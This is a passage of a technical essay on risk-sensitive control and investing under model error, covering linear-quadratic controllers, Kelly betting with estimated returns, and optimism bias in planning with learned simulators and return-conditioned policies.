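Suppose the true a is 1.4 but the controllers plan with 1.2. All except the one with β = 5 still stabilise the system. Under these, the deviation settles into a distribution with variance 1/(1 − (a − K)²), and the average reward per step is −½(1 + K²)/(1 − (a − K)²), where a is the true value.

| β | Average reward if a is 1.2, as modelled | Average reward if a is really 1.4 | Average reward with a correct model of 1.4 | Loss from error |
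|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −1.08 | −1.20 | −1.40 | −0.20 |
| 0 | −0.98 | −1.29 | −1.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | −1.36 | −5.82 | −2.41 | 3.41 |

The risk-seeking controller loses over thirty times as much as the risk-neutral one. Its wrong gain of 0.45 multiplies each deviation by 0.95, so disturbances fade slowly. The risk-averse controller benefits from the error, because with a correct model it would respond more strongly than is best for the average cost, and the underestimate of a weakens its response to nearly the best level.

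The order reverses when each controller is measured by its own criterion. The controller with β = 1 loses only 0.003 per step, because the lucky trajectories that dominate its criterion require little steering. The controller with β = −0.3 has an infinite loss, because its criterion falls to minus infinity once the true a exceeds about 1.26. An engineer who evaluated the risk-seeking controller by its own criterion would therefore hardly notice an error that more than doubles its average cost.

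The risk-seeking controller tolerates some other errors better. If a is correct but the actuator is stronger than modelled, a high gain overcorrects. The system is stable for true b between 0.19 and 2.1 at β = −0.3, and between 0.44 and 4.9 at β = 1, so the risk-seeking controller can handle an unexpectedly strong actuator but not a very weak one.

Errors in the noise estimate matter too, though they don't affect a risk-neutral controller. The gain depends on βσ², so a controller with β = 1 that overestimates the noise variance by a factor of more than 4.2 leaves the system unstable, even if its values of a and b are exact.

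A controller may also add noise to its actions, for instance to explore. Lleo and Runggaldier (2025), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian (LEQG) Problem*, study this case, averaging the cost over the added noise before taking the exponential. Jang shows that the optimal gain changes under this cost. In the example, adding noise of variance 1 to the actions of the controller with β = 1 lowers its gain from 0.45 to 0.32, because it treats its own random actions as additional steering that carries no penalty. Jang proves that the gain stays the same if the cost instead penalises the actions actually taken, including the noise, because a lucky random action is then penalised as much as a deliberate one.

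### Breakdown on the risk-averse side

Risk aversion is also limited, because the integral behind the Riccati equation is finite only if 1 + βσ²P is positive. For negative β, the exponential of the cost grows exponentially in the square of the noise, while the probability of large noise shrinks exponentially in the same square. If |β|σ²P reaches 1, the growth at least offsets the decay and the expectation is infinite.

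At that limit 1/P + βσ² = 0, so the Riccati equation gives P = q + a²r/b², and the critical value is

β = −1/(σ²(q + a²r/b²)).

In the example this threshold is −1/2.44, or about −0.41. Below it, every controller has a value of minus infinity over a long enough horizon, so the criterion cannot rank them. Whittle calls this "neurotic breakdown", as do the Stanford slides. In Vitale's terms, no noise maximises the stress, because worse noise always raises the cost by more than it raises the penalty for improbability.

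Whether a solution exists depends on both the horizon and the model. At β = −0.5, a plan that counts the cost of three successive states has a solution, with P rising from 1 to 1.96 and then to 2.43 as the calculation works backwards. A plan that counts four states has no solution, because 0.5 × 2.43 is more than 1. If a is 1.4, the critical value of β is −0.34, so an agent with β = −0.4 can plan for the system with a = 1.2 but not for the more unstable one.

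This failure is easier to notice than the risk-seeking one because the calculation stops with an infinite cost. On the risk-seeking side, it always returns a gain because, as Jang notes, the Riccati recursion always has a solution there. Since no reward exceeds zero, the criterion can't become infinite there either, though it can for an investor whose wealth has no upper limit.

The controllers just above the breakdown are also reasonable. As β approaches −0.41, the gain approaches 1.2, which cancels each deviation in one step, and the average reward approaches −1.22, only 25% worse than the risk-neutral controller's. On the risk-seeking side, the average reward becomes arbitrarily bad as β approaches 4.2. Milder risk aversion worsens the average less. In an example in the Stanford slides, one level of risk aversion raises the mean cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and lowers its standard deviation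 from 0.387 to 0.354.

Other risk-averse designs avoid the breakdown. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) compares the exponential controller with one that keeps the quadratic cost but penalises risky directions of the state more heavily. In a simulation, the two controllers behaved similarly only while the exponential parameter was below 0.006. The alternative was well-behaved at every setting, and at a comparable setting it regulated the state about as strictly with less control effort.

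### Worst-case control

Engineers who distrust their models often use *H-infinity control*, which treats the disturbance as an arbitrary sequence, without assigning it probabilities. It limits the ratio of the response's size to the disturbance's size, where size means the square root of the summed squares. The response consists of the state and the action, weighted as in the cost. The H-infinity norm is the largest ratio that any disturbance can produce.

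Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization for H₂ Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee*, restate the link to risk-averse control that Keith Glover and John Doyle found in 1988. Over an infinite horizon, the risk-averse criterion is finite exactly when the controller stabilises the system and the norm is below 1/√|β|. The criterion therefore includes a robustness requirement without a separate constraint. By the small-gain theorem, the system stays stable under any stable modelling error that feeds the response back as a disturbance, provided the error's own norm is below √|β|.

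Errors of δ in the model's a and ε in its b act as a disturbance of δx + εu, so at β = −0.3 the system is guaranteed to remain stable as long as √(δ² + ε²) is below 0.55. The actual limit, (1 − (a − K))/√(1 + K²), is 0.59, so the guarantee is nearly as strong as it could be. The limit is 0.46 for the risk-neutral controller and 0.23 at β = 1.

The relative-entropy floor for negative β leads to a similar result and shows where the sign enters. An error of δ in a is the same as noise whose mean is δx instead of zero, so each step adds δ²x²/(2σ²) to the relative entropy. Let X be the true average of x², and let j be the model's long-run cost per step by the risk-averse criterion. With q = r = σ² = 1, the floor becomes

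½(1 + K²)X ≤ j + δ²X/(2|β|).

If δ² is below |β|(1 + K²), the left side grows faster with X than the right, so X is bounded and the system must therefore be stable. At β = −0.3 this proves stability for errors in a up to 0.79, while the actual limit is 0.85. For δ = 0.2, where j is 1.89, it also guarantees an average reward of at least −2.02, and the controller actually gets −1.20.

For positive β, the duality provides only a ceiling on the reward:

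½(1 + K²)X ≥ j − δ²X/(2β).

Every large X satisfies this inequality, so it can't rule out instability. A finite criterion can't rule it out either, because every gain on the risk-seeking side has a finite criterion, including gains that leave the system unstable. Individual risk-seeking controllers may still be robust, as those with β near zero are in this example, but an engineer has to check each one separately.

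*Minimax control* keeps the random noise and lets an opponent distort its distribution. In Petersen's version, the distortion's relative entropy may grow with the squared size of a chosen signal, such as the state or the action. This suits errors in a and b, whose effects grow with the state and the action, and the framework also covers neglected dynamics and nonlinearities. The opponent always tries to raise the cost, so the equivalent problem has a negative β. A positive β would assume that the modelling errors lower the cost.

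The link to worst-case control doesn't depend on linearity. *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Output Feedback Control for Finite State Machines* (Baras and James, 1997) proves a version for systems with finitely many states and imperfect observations. As the noise shrinks and the risk aversion increases in proportion, the risk-averse problem becomes a game against a deterministic disturbance. If the value of that game is zero, the total cost can't exceed a fixed multiple of the total disturbance plus an allowance for the unknown initial state.

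### What the linear-Gaussian assumptions leave out

With a quadratic cost, the reward can't exceed zero, so there are no jackpots and luck can only bring the state close to its target. A risk-seeking controller fails in this problem by doing too little, unlike the agent with a false jackpot, which pursued a prize that didn't exist.

The breakdown occurs where it does because the noise is normal. If the probability of large disturbances fell exponentially with their size, instead of with its square, the risk-averse criterion would be minus infinity for every negative β. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) notes, however, that when the dynamics are bounded, the criterion is defined for any risk parameter. The value of −0.41 therefore depends on assuming that both the noise and its cost are unbounded.

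The linear model also assumes that the actuator has unlimited strength. If u can't exceed 1 in size and a is 1.2, then once the deviation exceeds 5, even full force can't offset its growth, and on average it keeps increasing. With a correct model, the standard deviation of x is 1.1 under the risk-neutral controller and 1.5 at β = 1. If the true a is 1.4, the threshold falls to 2.5, and the linear formula gives standard deviations of 1.3 and 3.1, respectively. A real risk-seeking controller could therefore lose control of the system well before reaching the limits in the table.

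Most nonlinear problems have no such formulas, and *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (2026) notes that explicit solutions to optimal control problems are hard to find in general. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (Watson, Abdulsamad and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual substitute, which is to optimise a linear approximation of the system. The approximation is a further source of model error.

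The controller in the example also measures the state exactly. When measurements are noisy, an ordinary linear-quadratic design separates into a Kalman filter that estimates the state and a controller that uses that estimate in place of the true state. Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, prove that an exponential criterion generally breaks this separation. The optimal controller is still linear, but its filter depends on the cost. In one dimension, the filter adds −βqV times the current estimate to the estimate's rate of change, where V is the filter's measure of uncertainty. For positive β, this pulls the estimate towards zero, the state with the lowest cost. The filter also computes a smaller V and so gives new measurements less weight. A risk-seeking controller with noisy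 measurements therefore underestimates deviations as well as undercorrecting them.

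## Investing with an uncertain rate of return

An investor's wealth has no upper limit, unlike the linear controller's reward. An investor also chooses how much to stake, so a model error changes the size of the bet as well as the choice of option. With one risky asset, a short formula in β gives the loss from a wrong estimate of the asset's return.

### Log wealth as the return

In risk-sensitive asset management, R is the logarithm of the investor's final wealth relative to a benchmark, such as a stock index. Lleo and Runggaldier trace the modern version to Bielecki and Pliska, who in 1999 let expected returns depend on changing economic factors. The problem was hard to solve directly because the investor's holdings multiply the market noise inside the exponential. In 2002 Kuroda and Nagai found a change of probabilities that turns it into a linear-exponential-quadratic problem with a Riccati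 equation. Davis and Lleo added the benchmark in 2008, and Lleo and Runggaldier now solve the problem directly using the duality with relative entropy.

If the benchmark is the investor's initial wealth, R is log W, where W is final wealth as a multiple of initial wealth. Then exp(βR) is W^β, which economists call power utility with a *coefficient of relative risk aversion* of 1 − β.

For β between 0 and 1, W^β is a concave function of W. The investor then seeks risk in log wealth but is still averse to risk in money, so "risk-seeking" is a weaker description here than it was for the agent that bought a ticket. A bet that doubles or halves the investor's wealth with equal probability leaves 1.25 times the initial wealth on average. The investor values this bet at 1.125 times initial wealth if β = 0.5, at exactly 1 if β = 0, and at 0.8 if β = −1. With β = 0.5, the investor accepts the bet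 but would rather have its average payoff for certain. The investor becomes indifferent to risk in money only at β = 1.

### The best holding in one asset

Suppose cash earns no interest, and one risky asset has an expected return of μ a year and a volatility of σ, the standard deviation of its yearly return. If cash did earn interest, μ would be the asset's expected return minus the interest rate. The investor keeps h times their wealth in the asset, trading continuously to hold h constant. If h is 2, they have borrowed an amount equal to their wealth.

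After T years, log wealth is normally distributed with mean (hμ − h²σ²/2)T and variance h²σ²T. The term h²σ²/2 is the cost of compounding: a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves the investor 1% poorer. For a normal distribution the mean–variance formula is exact, so the certainty equivalent per year is

hμ − h²σ²/2 + βh²σ²/2 = hμ − (1 − β)h²σ²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

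h = μ/((1 − β)σ²).

At β = 0 this is the Kelly holding, μ/σ². *Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) notes that Merton proved that in continuous time every power utility leads to a fixed multiple of the Kelly holding. The multiple here is 1/(1 − β). An investor with β = −1 holds half the Kelly amount, a *fractional Kelly* strategy, and one with β = 0.5 holds twice that amount, which gamblers call overbetting.

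At β = 1 the penalty on h² disappears, and above 1 it becomes a bonus. There is then no finite best holding, so without a leverage limit the investor would borrow without end. With a limit, an investor with β = 1 takes the largest holding allowed whenever the estimate of μ is positive, however small. Lleo and Runggaldier therefore require β to be below 1. They consider the range between 0 and 1 of limited practical interest because it leads to overbetting.

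With a benchmark, the investor also holds a multiple 1 − 1/(1 − β) of a portfolio that tracks it. At β = −1, the investor holds half the Kelly portfolio and half the tracking portfolio. At β = 0.5 the multiple is −1, so the investor sells the tracking portfolio short and holds twice the Kelly portfolio. When returns depend on changing factors, the investor also holds a third portfolio that hedges against changes in those factors.

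The formula for h also gives the Kelly holding for an asset whose return is μ/(1 − β). An investor with β = 0.5 holds the same amount as a Kelly investor who believes the return is twice its true value. A risk preference and an error in the estimated return can therefore change the holding in the same way, and when both are present their effects multiply.

### A return of 5% mistaken for 9%

If the investor estimates the return as μ + e, the holding is too large by e/((1 − β)σ²). The certainty equivalent is a quadratic function of h, so its shortfall is (1 − β)σ²/2 times the square of that excess, or

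loss = e²/(2(1 − β)σ²).

A higher β therefore increases the loss from the same error, measured by the investor's own criterion. It also raises the value the investor could have had with a correct estimate, μ²/(2(1 − β)σ²), by the same factor, so the loss as a share of that value is e²/μ² regardless of β.

Suppose μ is 5% and σ is 20%, so that the Kelly holding is 1.25. Overestimating μ at 9% costs an investor 1% a year at β = −1, 2% at β = 0 and 4% at β = 0.5, measured by that investor's own criterion. In all three cases, the loss is 64% of the value available.

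The comparison is harsher when made by the growth rate of wealth, hμ − h²σ²/2. Over a long enough period, wealth almost certainly grows at an average rate close to this.

| β | Holding with a correct estimate | Growth if the estimate is 1% | Growth if the estimate is 5% | Growth if the estimate is 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.625 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0% | 0% | −18% |

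The investor with β = 0.5 has no growth even with a correct estimate, because at twice the Kelly holding the loss from compounding cancels the whole return. Growth is positive only if the estimate is below 2(1 − β)μ. That limit is 20% at β = −1, 10% at β = 0 and 5% at β = 0.5. The last limit equals μ, so at β = 0.5 any overestimate makes growth negative.

An overestimate benefits the investor with β = −1 because it moves the holding closer to Kelly. The underestimate of a benefited the risk-averse controller in a similar way. An underestimate of the return moves the investor with β = 0.5 closer to Kelly, and this investor's wealth grows fastest of the three when the estimate is 1%. But the two errors are far from cancelling out. If estimates of 1% and 9% are equally likely, average growth is 1.8% at β = −1, 1.1% at β = 0 and −8% at β = 0.5.

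The overstatement is e times the holding, because the model overstates the return on each unit of wealth in the asset by e. With the estimate of 9%, the overstatement is 4.5% a year at β = −1, 9% at β = 0 and 18% at β = 0.5. It is the same measured by growth or by the investor's own criterion, since the error shifts log wealth by the same amount on every path.

The two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the most leveraged investor has been harmed. With a holding of 4.5 and a true return of 5%, the investor with β = 0.5 still has a certainty equivalent of 2.25% a year, which is better than holding only cash. After 20 years, median wealth is under 3% of the initial amount and the chance of a profit is about 19%, but average wealth is 90 times the initial amount. The few paths that produce this average also dominate the criterion, and they become less probable as the horizon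 lengthens.

### How well anyone can know the return

An error of 4% in the estimated average return is ordinary. The estimate depends only on the first and last prices of the period, so observing prices more often doesn't improve it. With T years of data, its standard error is σ/√T, which is 4% for σ = 20% and T = 25. Reducing it to 1% would take 400 years of data. Volatility is much easier to measure because every price movement during the period provides evidence about it.

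Kan and Zhou (2005), in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Parameter Uncertainty*, calculated the average loss exactly for an investor who treats estimates as true. Their investor maximises expected return minus half of γ times the variance, and with γ = 1 − β this is the same objective as the yearly certainty equivalent above. For N assets with known covariances and T periods of data, the expected loss is

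N/(2(1 − β)T).

This loss does not depend on the returns or the volatilities. For one asset and 25 years of data, it is 1% a year at β = −1, 2% at β = 0 and 4% at β = 0.5. The formula for the expected loss of growth has (1 − β)² in place of 1 − β, which gives 0.5%, 2% and 8% for the same values of β. The investor with β = 0.5 therefore loses four times as much as the one with β = −1 when each loss is measured by that investor's own criterion, and sixteen times as much when both are measured by growth.

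The amount of data needed to make investing worthwhile doesn't depend on β. With known covariances, the investor does better on average than holding cash only if N/T is below the square of the best portfolio's *Sharpe ratio*, which is its expected excess return divided by its volatility. In the one-asset example, the Sharpe ratio is 0.25, so the investor needs more than 16 years of data.

Estimating the covariances as well makes matters worse. Kan and Zhou show that the holdings are then too large on average, by a factor of T/(T − N − 2) for N assets and T months of data. This factor is 1.25 for ten assets and 60 months, so even cautious investors bet more on average than they intend. If the best portfolio of ten assets has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.2, the plain method needs about 296 months of data before it does better than cash.

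In 1989, Richard Michaud described portfolio optimisers as maximisers of estimation error, because they put the most money into assets whose returns the data happen to overstate. This makes the optimiser's curse worse, because the overestimate determines both which asset the investor picks and how much of it they buy.

Studies from the 1990s link the damage from estimation error to the investor's attitude to risk. Chopra and Ziemba (1993) perturbed the inputs for a portfolio of ten large US stocks. Errors in expected returns caused losses over ten times as large as errors in variances did, and over twenty times as large as errors in covariances did. These gaps widened as the investor's risk tolerance rose. Because the investors had to keep all their money in the stocks, a very cautious one would look for the mix with the lowest variance and hardly use the expected returns, while a tolerant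 one would choose mainly by them. *Estimation Risk in Portfolio Selection* likewise finds estimation error more severe for investors with high risk tolerance, as well as in small samples, both for mean–variance portfolios and for a method that measures risk by the mean absolute deviation.

Kan and Zhou qualify Chopra and Ziemba's result. When the number of assets is large relative to the number of observations, errors in covariances are no longer negligible, and they magnify the effect of errors in expected returns. With ten assets and 60 months of data, the loss from this interaction is almost as large as the loss from errors in expected returns alone.

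### Correcting for estimation error

An investor can make a simple correction by holding less than the estimates suggest. With known covariances, Kan and Zhou's best multiplier for N assets and T years of data is S²/(S² + N/T), where S is the Sharpe ratio. In the one-asset example with 25 years of data, the multiplier is 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.04), or 0.61. A Kelly investor who multiplies the holding by 0.61 raises expected growth from 1.1% to 1.9%, and behaves like someone with β = −0.64 who takes the estimate at face value. An investor may therefore use fractional Kelly because of doubt about the data rather than dislike of risk. Hakobyan and Lototsky cite work by Rising and Wyner that reaches a similar equivalence by shrinking the estimated return towards the interest rate.

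The best multiplier is the same for every β, so it doesn't compensate for risk-seeking. At β = 0.5, it raises expected growth from −8% to zero, the same as with perfect knowledge. The multiplier depends on the true Sharpe ratio, which the investor also has to estimate.

Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, try options as another remedy. In their simulations, a stock rises or falls by a factor of 1.5 in each round, with equal probability, while a bond pays 5%. The Kelly investor should put 20% of their wealth in the stock, but an investor who mistakenly believes the factor is 3 puts in 46%. With these numbers, the mistake lowers growth from 5.2% to 4.7% a round, slightly less than the 4.9% from holding only the bond.

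Lillo and colleagues then let the investor trade put options, which pay out when the stock falls. If the investor's estimates are correct, the options add nothing, because the stock and bond can already reproduce their payoffs. If the estimates are wrong, buying options does better than holding none when the stock moves more than expected, and selling them does better when it moves less. Neither buying nor selling is better for every error, but the paper shows that a suitable mixture of a portfolio with options and one without is robust in the long run. The mixture protects against the error without requiring a more cautious β, although the result is for a market with only two possible price movements per round.

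Unlike an agent that avoids a disaster it wrongly expects, a pessimistic investor keeps receiving evidence that could correct the mistake, because investors see an asset's price whether or not they own it. Lleo and Runggaldier (2023), in *On the Separation of Estimation and Control in Risk-Sensitive Investment Problems*, note that the investment strategy doesn't affect the observations. They find conditions under which the investor can first estimate the hidden drivers of returns in the ordinary way and then use the result to choose holdings. Under these conditions, the estimate doesn't have to depend on β, unlike the estimate used by a risk-sensitive controller with noisy measurements.

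Lleo and Runggaldier (2026), in *Exploratory Randomization for Discrete-Time Risk-Sensitive Benchmarked Investment Management with Reinforcement Learning*, call expected returns notoriously difficult to estimate and propose learning a strategy directly from market data, with random variation added to the holdings. For a risk-averse investor (negative β), the criterion stays finite only if the variance of this variation is below a bound, which is tighter for more risk-averse investors, more volatile assets and longer intervals between trades. With one asset and interval Δt, the bound is 1/(|β|(1 − β)σ²Δt). Kelly investors have no such bound, and neither do risk-seeking investors (β between 0 and 1), whose criterion stays finite whatever the variance.

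### Infinite expected utility

Investors who know that their estimate is uncertain can include the uncertainty in the model. Suppose they treat the true return as normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and fix the holding for T years. The uncertainty adds h²s²T² to the variance of log wealth, and the best holding becomes

h = m/((1 − β)σ² − βs²T).

Accounting for uncertainty about the return makes the risk-averse investor more careful and the risk-seeking one more reckless. With m = 5%, s = 4%, σ = 20% and a horizon of ten years, the holding falls from 0.625 to 0.52 at β = −1, stays at 1.25 at β = 0, and rises from 2.5 to 4.17 at β = 0.5. At that last holding, wealth shrinks by 14% a year if the true return is 5%. As with the ticket machine that either always pays or never does, the uncertainty compounds over time, so the chance that the return is 10% or more becomes increasingly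 attractive to the risk-seeking investor.

At β = 0.5, the denominator reaches zero at a horizon of 25 years. For horizons of 25 years or longer, no finite holding is best, even though β is well below 1.

A similar failure occurs when the return changes over time. Kim and Omberg (1996), in *Dynamic Nonmyopic Portfolio Behavior*, studied an investor whose reward for risk (excess return divided by volatility) fluctuates around an average. They found cases in which investors with long but finite horizons "can attain nirvana", meaning infinite expected utility. Honda and Kamimura (2005), in *On the Verification Theorem of Continuous-Time Optimal Portfolio Problems*, prove that this problem always has a solution for negative β. For β between 0 and 1, the solution to the Riccati equation can become infinite at a finite horizon.

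Whether the solution to Honda and Kamimura's Riccati equation stays finite depends on parameters that are hard to estimate. In one example, the reward for risk returns to its average at a rate of 0.1 a year, with a volatility of 0.2 and shocks unrelated to those in the asset's price. At β = 0.5, the solution then becomes infinite at a horizon of about 12 years. If the volatility of the reward is 0.1, the solution is finite at every horizon. An investor with a 15-year horizon who is unsure which volatility is right therefore doesn't know whether the investment problem has a solution.

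With the higher volatility and a horizon of 16 years, the Kelly strategy and the strategy that always holds twice as much both have infinite value at β = 0.5, so the criterion can't choose between them. For the linear controller, the breakdown was on the risk-averse side. In both cases, the failure is on the side where the tilted distribution gives more weight to large values of a quantity with no upper limit, which is cost for the controller and wealth for the investor.

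The failure is also easy to miss because the closed-form solution of the Riccati equation, which contains a tangent, gives finite numbers again beyond the critical horizon. Only a separate proof, called verification, shows that these numbers don't solve the investor's problem. According to Honda and Kamimura, Korn and Kraft observed that researchers often skip this step because it is mathematically demanding. *On the Stability of Continuous‐Time Portfolio Problems with Stochastic Opportunity Set* (Korn and Kraft, 2004) gives counterexamples in which uncritical use of the standard methods misleads, covering markets where interest rates, volatility or the reward for risk change over time.

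### Is leverage to blame?

These losses could be attributed to borrowing rather than to the investor's attitude to risk. If borrowing were banned in the example with an estimate of 9%, all three investors would hold exactly 1, since even the cautious investor, with β = −1, wants 1.125. Each would then have growth of 3%. With a correct estimate and the same ban, the investor with β = 0.5 would again have growth of 3%, compared with 2.3% for the cautious investor. A leverage limit can thus remove the whole loss from error for a risk-seeking investor, because it keeps the holding the same under both estimates.

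An investor can overbet without borrowing. *On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) considers a repeated bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it otherwise. Growth is highest, at 4.0% per bet, when the stake is two thirds of wealth. Staking everything gives −1.7%. The formula μ/σ² gives a stake of 1.65 times wealth, so a Kelly investor who uses it and can't borrow stakes everything and loses money in the long run. The formula assumes many small price movements, and it fails here because the losses are rare and large.

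The exact stakes for other values of β show the effect of risk-seeking without any leverage. For this bet, the ratio of wealth after a win to wealth after a loss, (1 + 0.15h)/(1 − 0.95h), has to equal 3^(1/(1 − β)). If the investor's model puts the probability of a loss at 3% instead of 5%, the 3 becomes 5.1.

| β | Stake with a correct model | Growth per bet | Stake if the model says 3% | Growth per bet |
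|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.41 | 3.2% | 0.55 | 3.8% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 4.0% | 0.82 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.9% | 1 | −1.7% |

The ranking is the same as in the leveraged example. The error helps the risk-averse investor, lowers the Kelly investor's growth by half a percentage point and turns the risk-seeking investor's growth negative. Even the Kelly stake is uncomfortable in practice. Hsieh and Barmish estimated its expected largest fall from a peak at about 90%, and had to cut the stake to roughly 0.1 to reduce that to 20%.

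The objection is right that risk-seeking raises the loss in these examples because the investor can increase the stake, so anything that prevents this limits the loss. But a useful limit has to be close to the Kelly holding, which is 1.25 for the first asset and 0.67 for Hsieh and Barmish's bet, and estimating that holding requires the same uncertain inputs. If the investor with β = 0.5 sets the limit at the estimated Kelly holding of 2.25, growth rises from −18% to 1.1%. This is the same growth the Kelly investor gets, because the limit removes the effect of β but not the error in the estimate.

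## Planning in a learned simulator

An agent that plans in a simulator fitted to data generates imaginary trajectories and trains a policy on them. Unlike an investor watching market prices, it gets no evidence against a wrong estimate until it acts in the real environment, because it sees only what the simulator predicts.

### How planning finds a simulator's errors

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) studies *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. A model fitted to these transitions has to extrapolate to actions they don't cover, and it will overestimate the reward that some of those actions lead to. *Model exploitation* occurs when the policy then chooses actions that the model wrongly predicts will lead to high reward.

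Training in the simulator makes this outcome likely. When the policy tries an overrated action, it receives a false reward and becomes more likely to repeat the action, which produces more simulated data from the same faulty region. In the real environment, lower rewards would correct the mistake, but the simulator repeats it every time. Planning also searches far more options than a choice among a few gambles offers. Five possible actions over ten steps give nearly ten million sequences, so planning can find errors that a random trial would almost never hit. Errors can also build up along a trajectory, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction.

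None of this requires a positive β. Rigter and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step problem in which the reward equals the next state. A risk-neutral agent picks the action 1, which lies outside the data. An agent that judges each action by the average of the worst 10% of its predicted outcomes picks −0.35, which lies within the data. It prefers −0.35 to 0.4, the recorded action with the highest average, because the outcomes at 0.4 are noisier.

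### Assumed luck

A positive β adds a second problem when the tilt applies to environment noise. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross ten icy tiles. A delivery pays 10, and a slip on any tile ends the trip with nothing. In the simulator, the robot has a 10% chance of slipping on each tile, so it gets across 35% of the time. Fitting chains costs 2, but reduces the chance of slipping to 2% per tile and raises the chance of getting across to 82%. The expected payoff is 3.5 without chains and 6.2 with them, so a risk-neutral robot fits them.

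A robot with β = 0.5 values the trip at 7.9 without chains and 7.6 with them, so it leaves them off. Its tilted distribution gives the crossing without chains a 99% chance of success, which would make chains a waste of money. The linear controller that treated noise as a second actuator made the same mistake of substituting assumed luck for effort.

Suppose the simulator is wrong and the robot actually slips on 15% of tiles without chains. Without them, it gets across 20% of the time and earns 2.0 on average. With a correct model, the robot with β = 0.5 would value the trip without chains at 6.8 and would fit them, so the error lowers its expected return by 4.2. The risk-neutral robot loses nothing, because it fits the chains under either model.

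An error in the other direction favors the risk-seeking robot. If a robot without chains really slips on only 3% of tiles, its trip yields 7.4 on average. The risk-neutral robot then loses 1.2 by fitting chains it doesn't need, while the robot with β = 0.5 loses nothing.

### Conditioning on success

Some planning methods build in this optimism even though no one chose to make the agent risk-seeking. One such method, *control as inference*, defines a success signal whose probability is proportional to exp(βR), conditions on the signal having occurred, and infers which actions probably led to it. By Bayes' theorem, the result is the tilted distribution for a positive β, which covers the environment's transitions as well as the agent's actions.

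Let p(a|s) be the policy assumed before conditioning, r(s,a) the reward for action a in state s, and s' the next state. Working backwards from the end, without discounting, gives

- Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s'))];
- V(s) = (1/β) log Σ p(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)), summed over actions.

The second line tilts the choice of action, which the agent controls. The first tilts the next state, which it doesn't.

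The standard correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. Among the trajectory distributions that keep the model's transition probabilities, the agent looks for the one with the smallest relative entropy to the tilted distribution. By the duality formula, this amounts to maximising the expected return minus 1/β times a relative entropy that now counts only departures from p(a|s). The first line becomes

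Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')],

and the second stays as it was.

With the correction, a higher β makes the robot choose the option with the better average more reliably, instead of relying more on luck. Suppose that the robot fits chains half the time before conditioning, and that the simulator's 10% is right. Without the correction, conditioning on success makes it leave the chains off 54% of the time at β = 0.5 and 76% at β = 1. Holding the dynamics fixed lowers these figures to 21% and 6%.

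Soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, has this corrected form. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Enders, Harrison and Schiffer, 2024) describes a version whose policy weights each action by exp(Q/α), where α corresponds to 1/β, and which computes Q with an ordinary average over next states. Such algorithms use an objective that rewards randomness in the policy, which Noorani and colleagues call a special case of the exponential criterion with positive β. But their derivation maximises over transitions as well as actions, so the two objectives match only when the environment is deterministic.

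Holding the dynamics fixed doesn't correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator wrongly predicts a 1% chance of slipping without chains, the expected payoff of going without them is 9.0 in the simulator, and the corrected planner will usually leave them off too.

### Policies conditioned on a high return

The same mistake can occur without an explicit simulator. *Decision Transformer* trains a neural network on recorded trajectories to predict the next action from the situation and the return that followed. The user then asks for a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* why this fails in a random environment.

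Their simplest example has three actions, which the recorded policy took equally often. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the trajectories with a return of 1, two thirds took the sure payment and one third took the gamble. A policy that copies them earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. Selecting on the return removes every lost gamble from the sample, so the gamble appears to pay 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already correct.

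The exponential tilt gives almost the same policy as conditioning on a return of 1. Without the third action, and with an agent that starts by choosing equally between the other two, both methods take the gamble 33% of the time when the tilt uses β = 1. Holding the dynamics fixed lowers this to 2.9% and gives an average return of 0.90. An agent that took the action with the higher certainty equivalent would accept the sure payment at every β, because a gamble that pays at most 1 and sometimes loses is worth less than a certain 1. In this example, then, the harm comes from copying the tilted distribution's actions, not from how the criterion ranks them.

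Paster and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. Their remedy, *ESPER*, sorts trajectories into clusters that are independent of the environment's randomness, then conditions the policy on a cluster's average return rather than the return of a single trajectory. In the gambling example, a cluster could contain all the trajectories that took the same action, including both wins and losses.

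They tested this on three tasks in which the best possible average is 1. On the gambling task, with 100,000 steps of random play as data, Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, while ESPER and conservative Q-learning, an offline method that estimates the value of actions, both scored 1.0. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, Decision Transformer scored 0.57, conservative Q-learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Decision Transformer did no better with all 5 million frames than with 5% of them. The third task was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to play in the rightmost column. ESPER scored 0.99, but the paper gives conflicting figures for Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and 0.2 in the text.

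Most benchmarks for offline learning at the time were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. In a deterministic environment, a sequence of actions that earned a high return once will earn it again.

### Noise and disagreement between models

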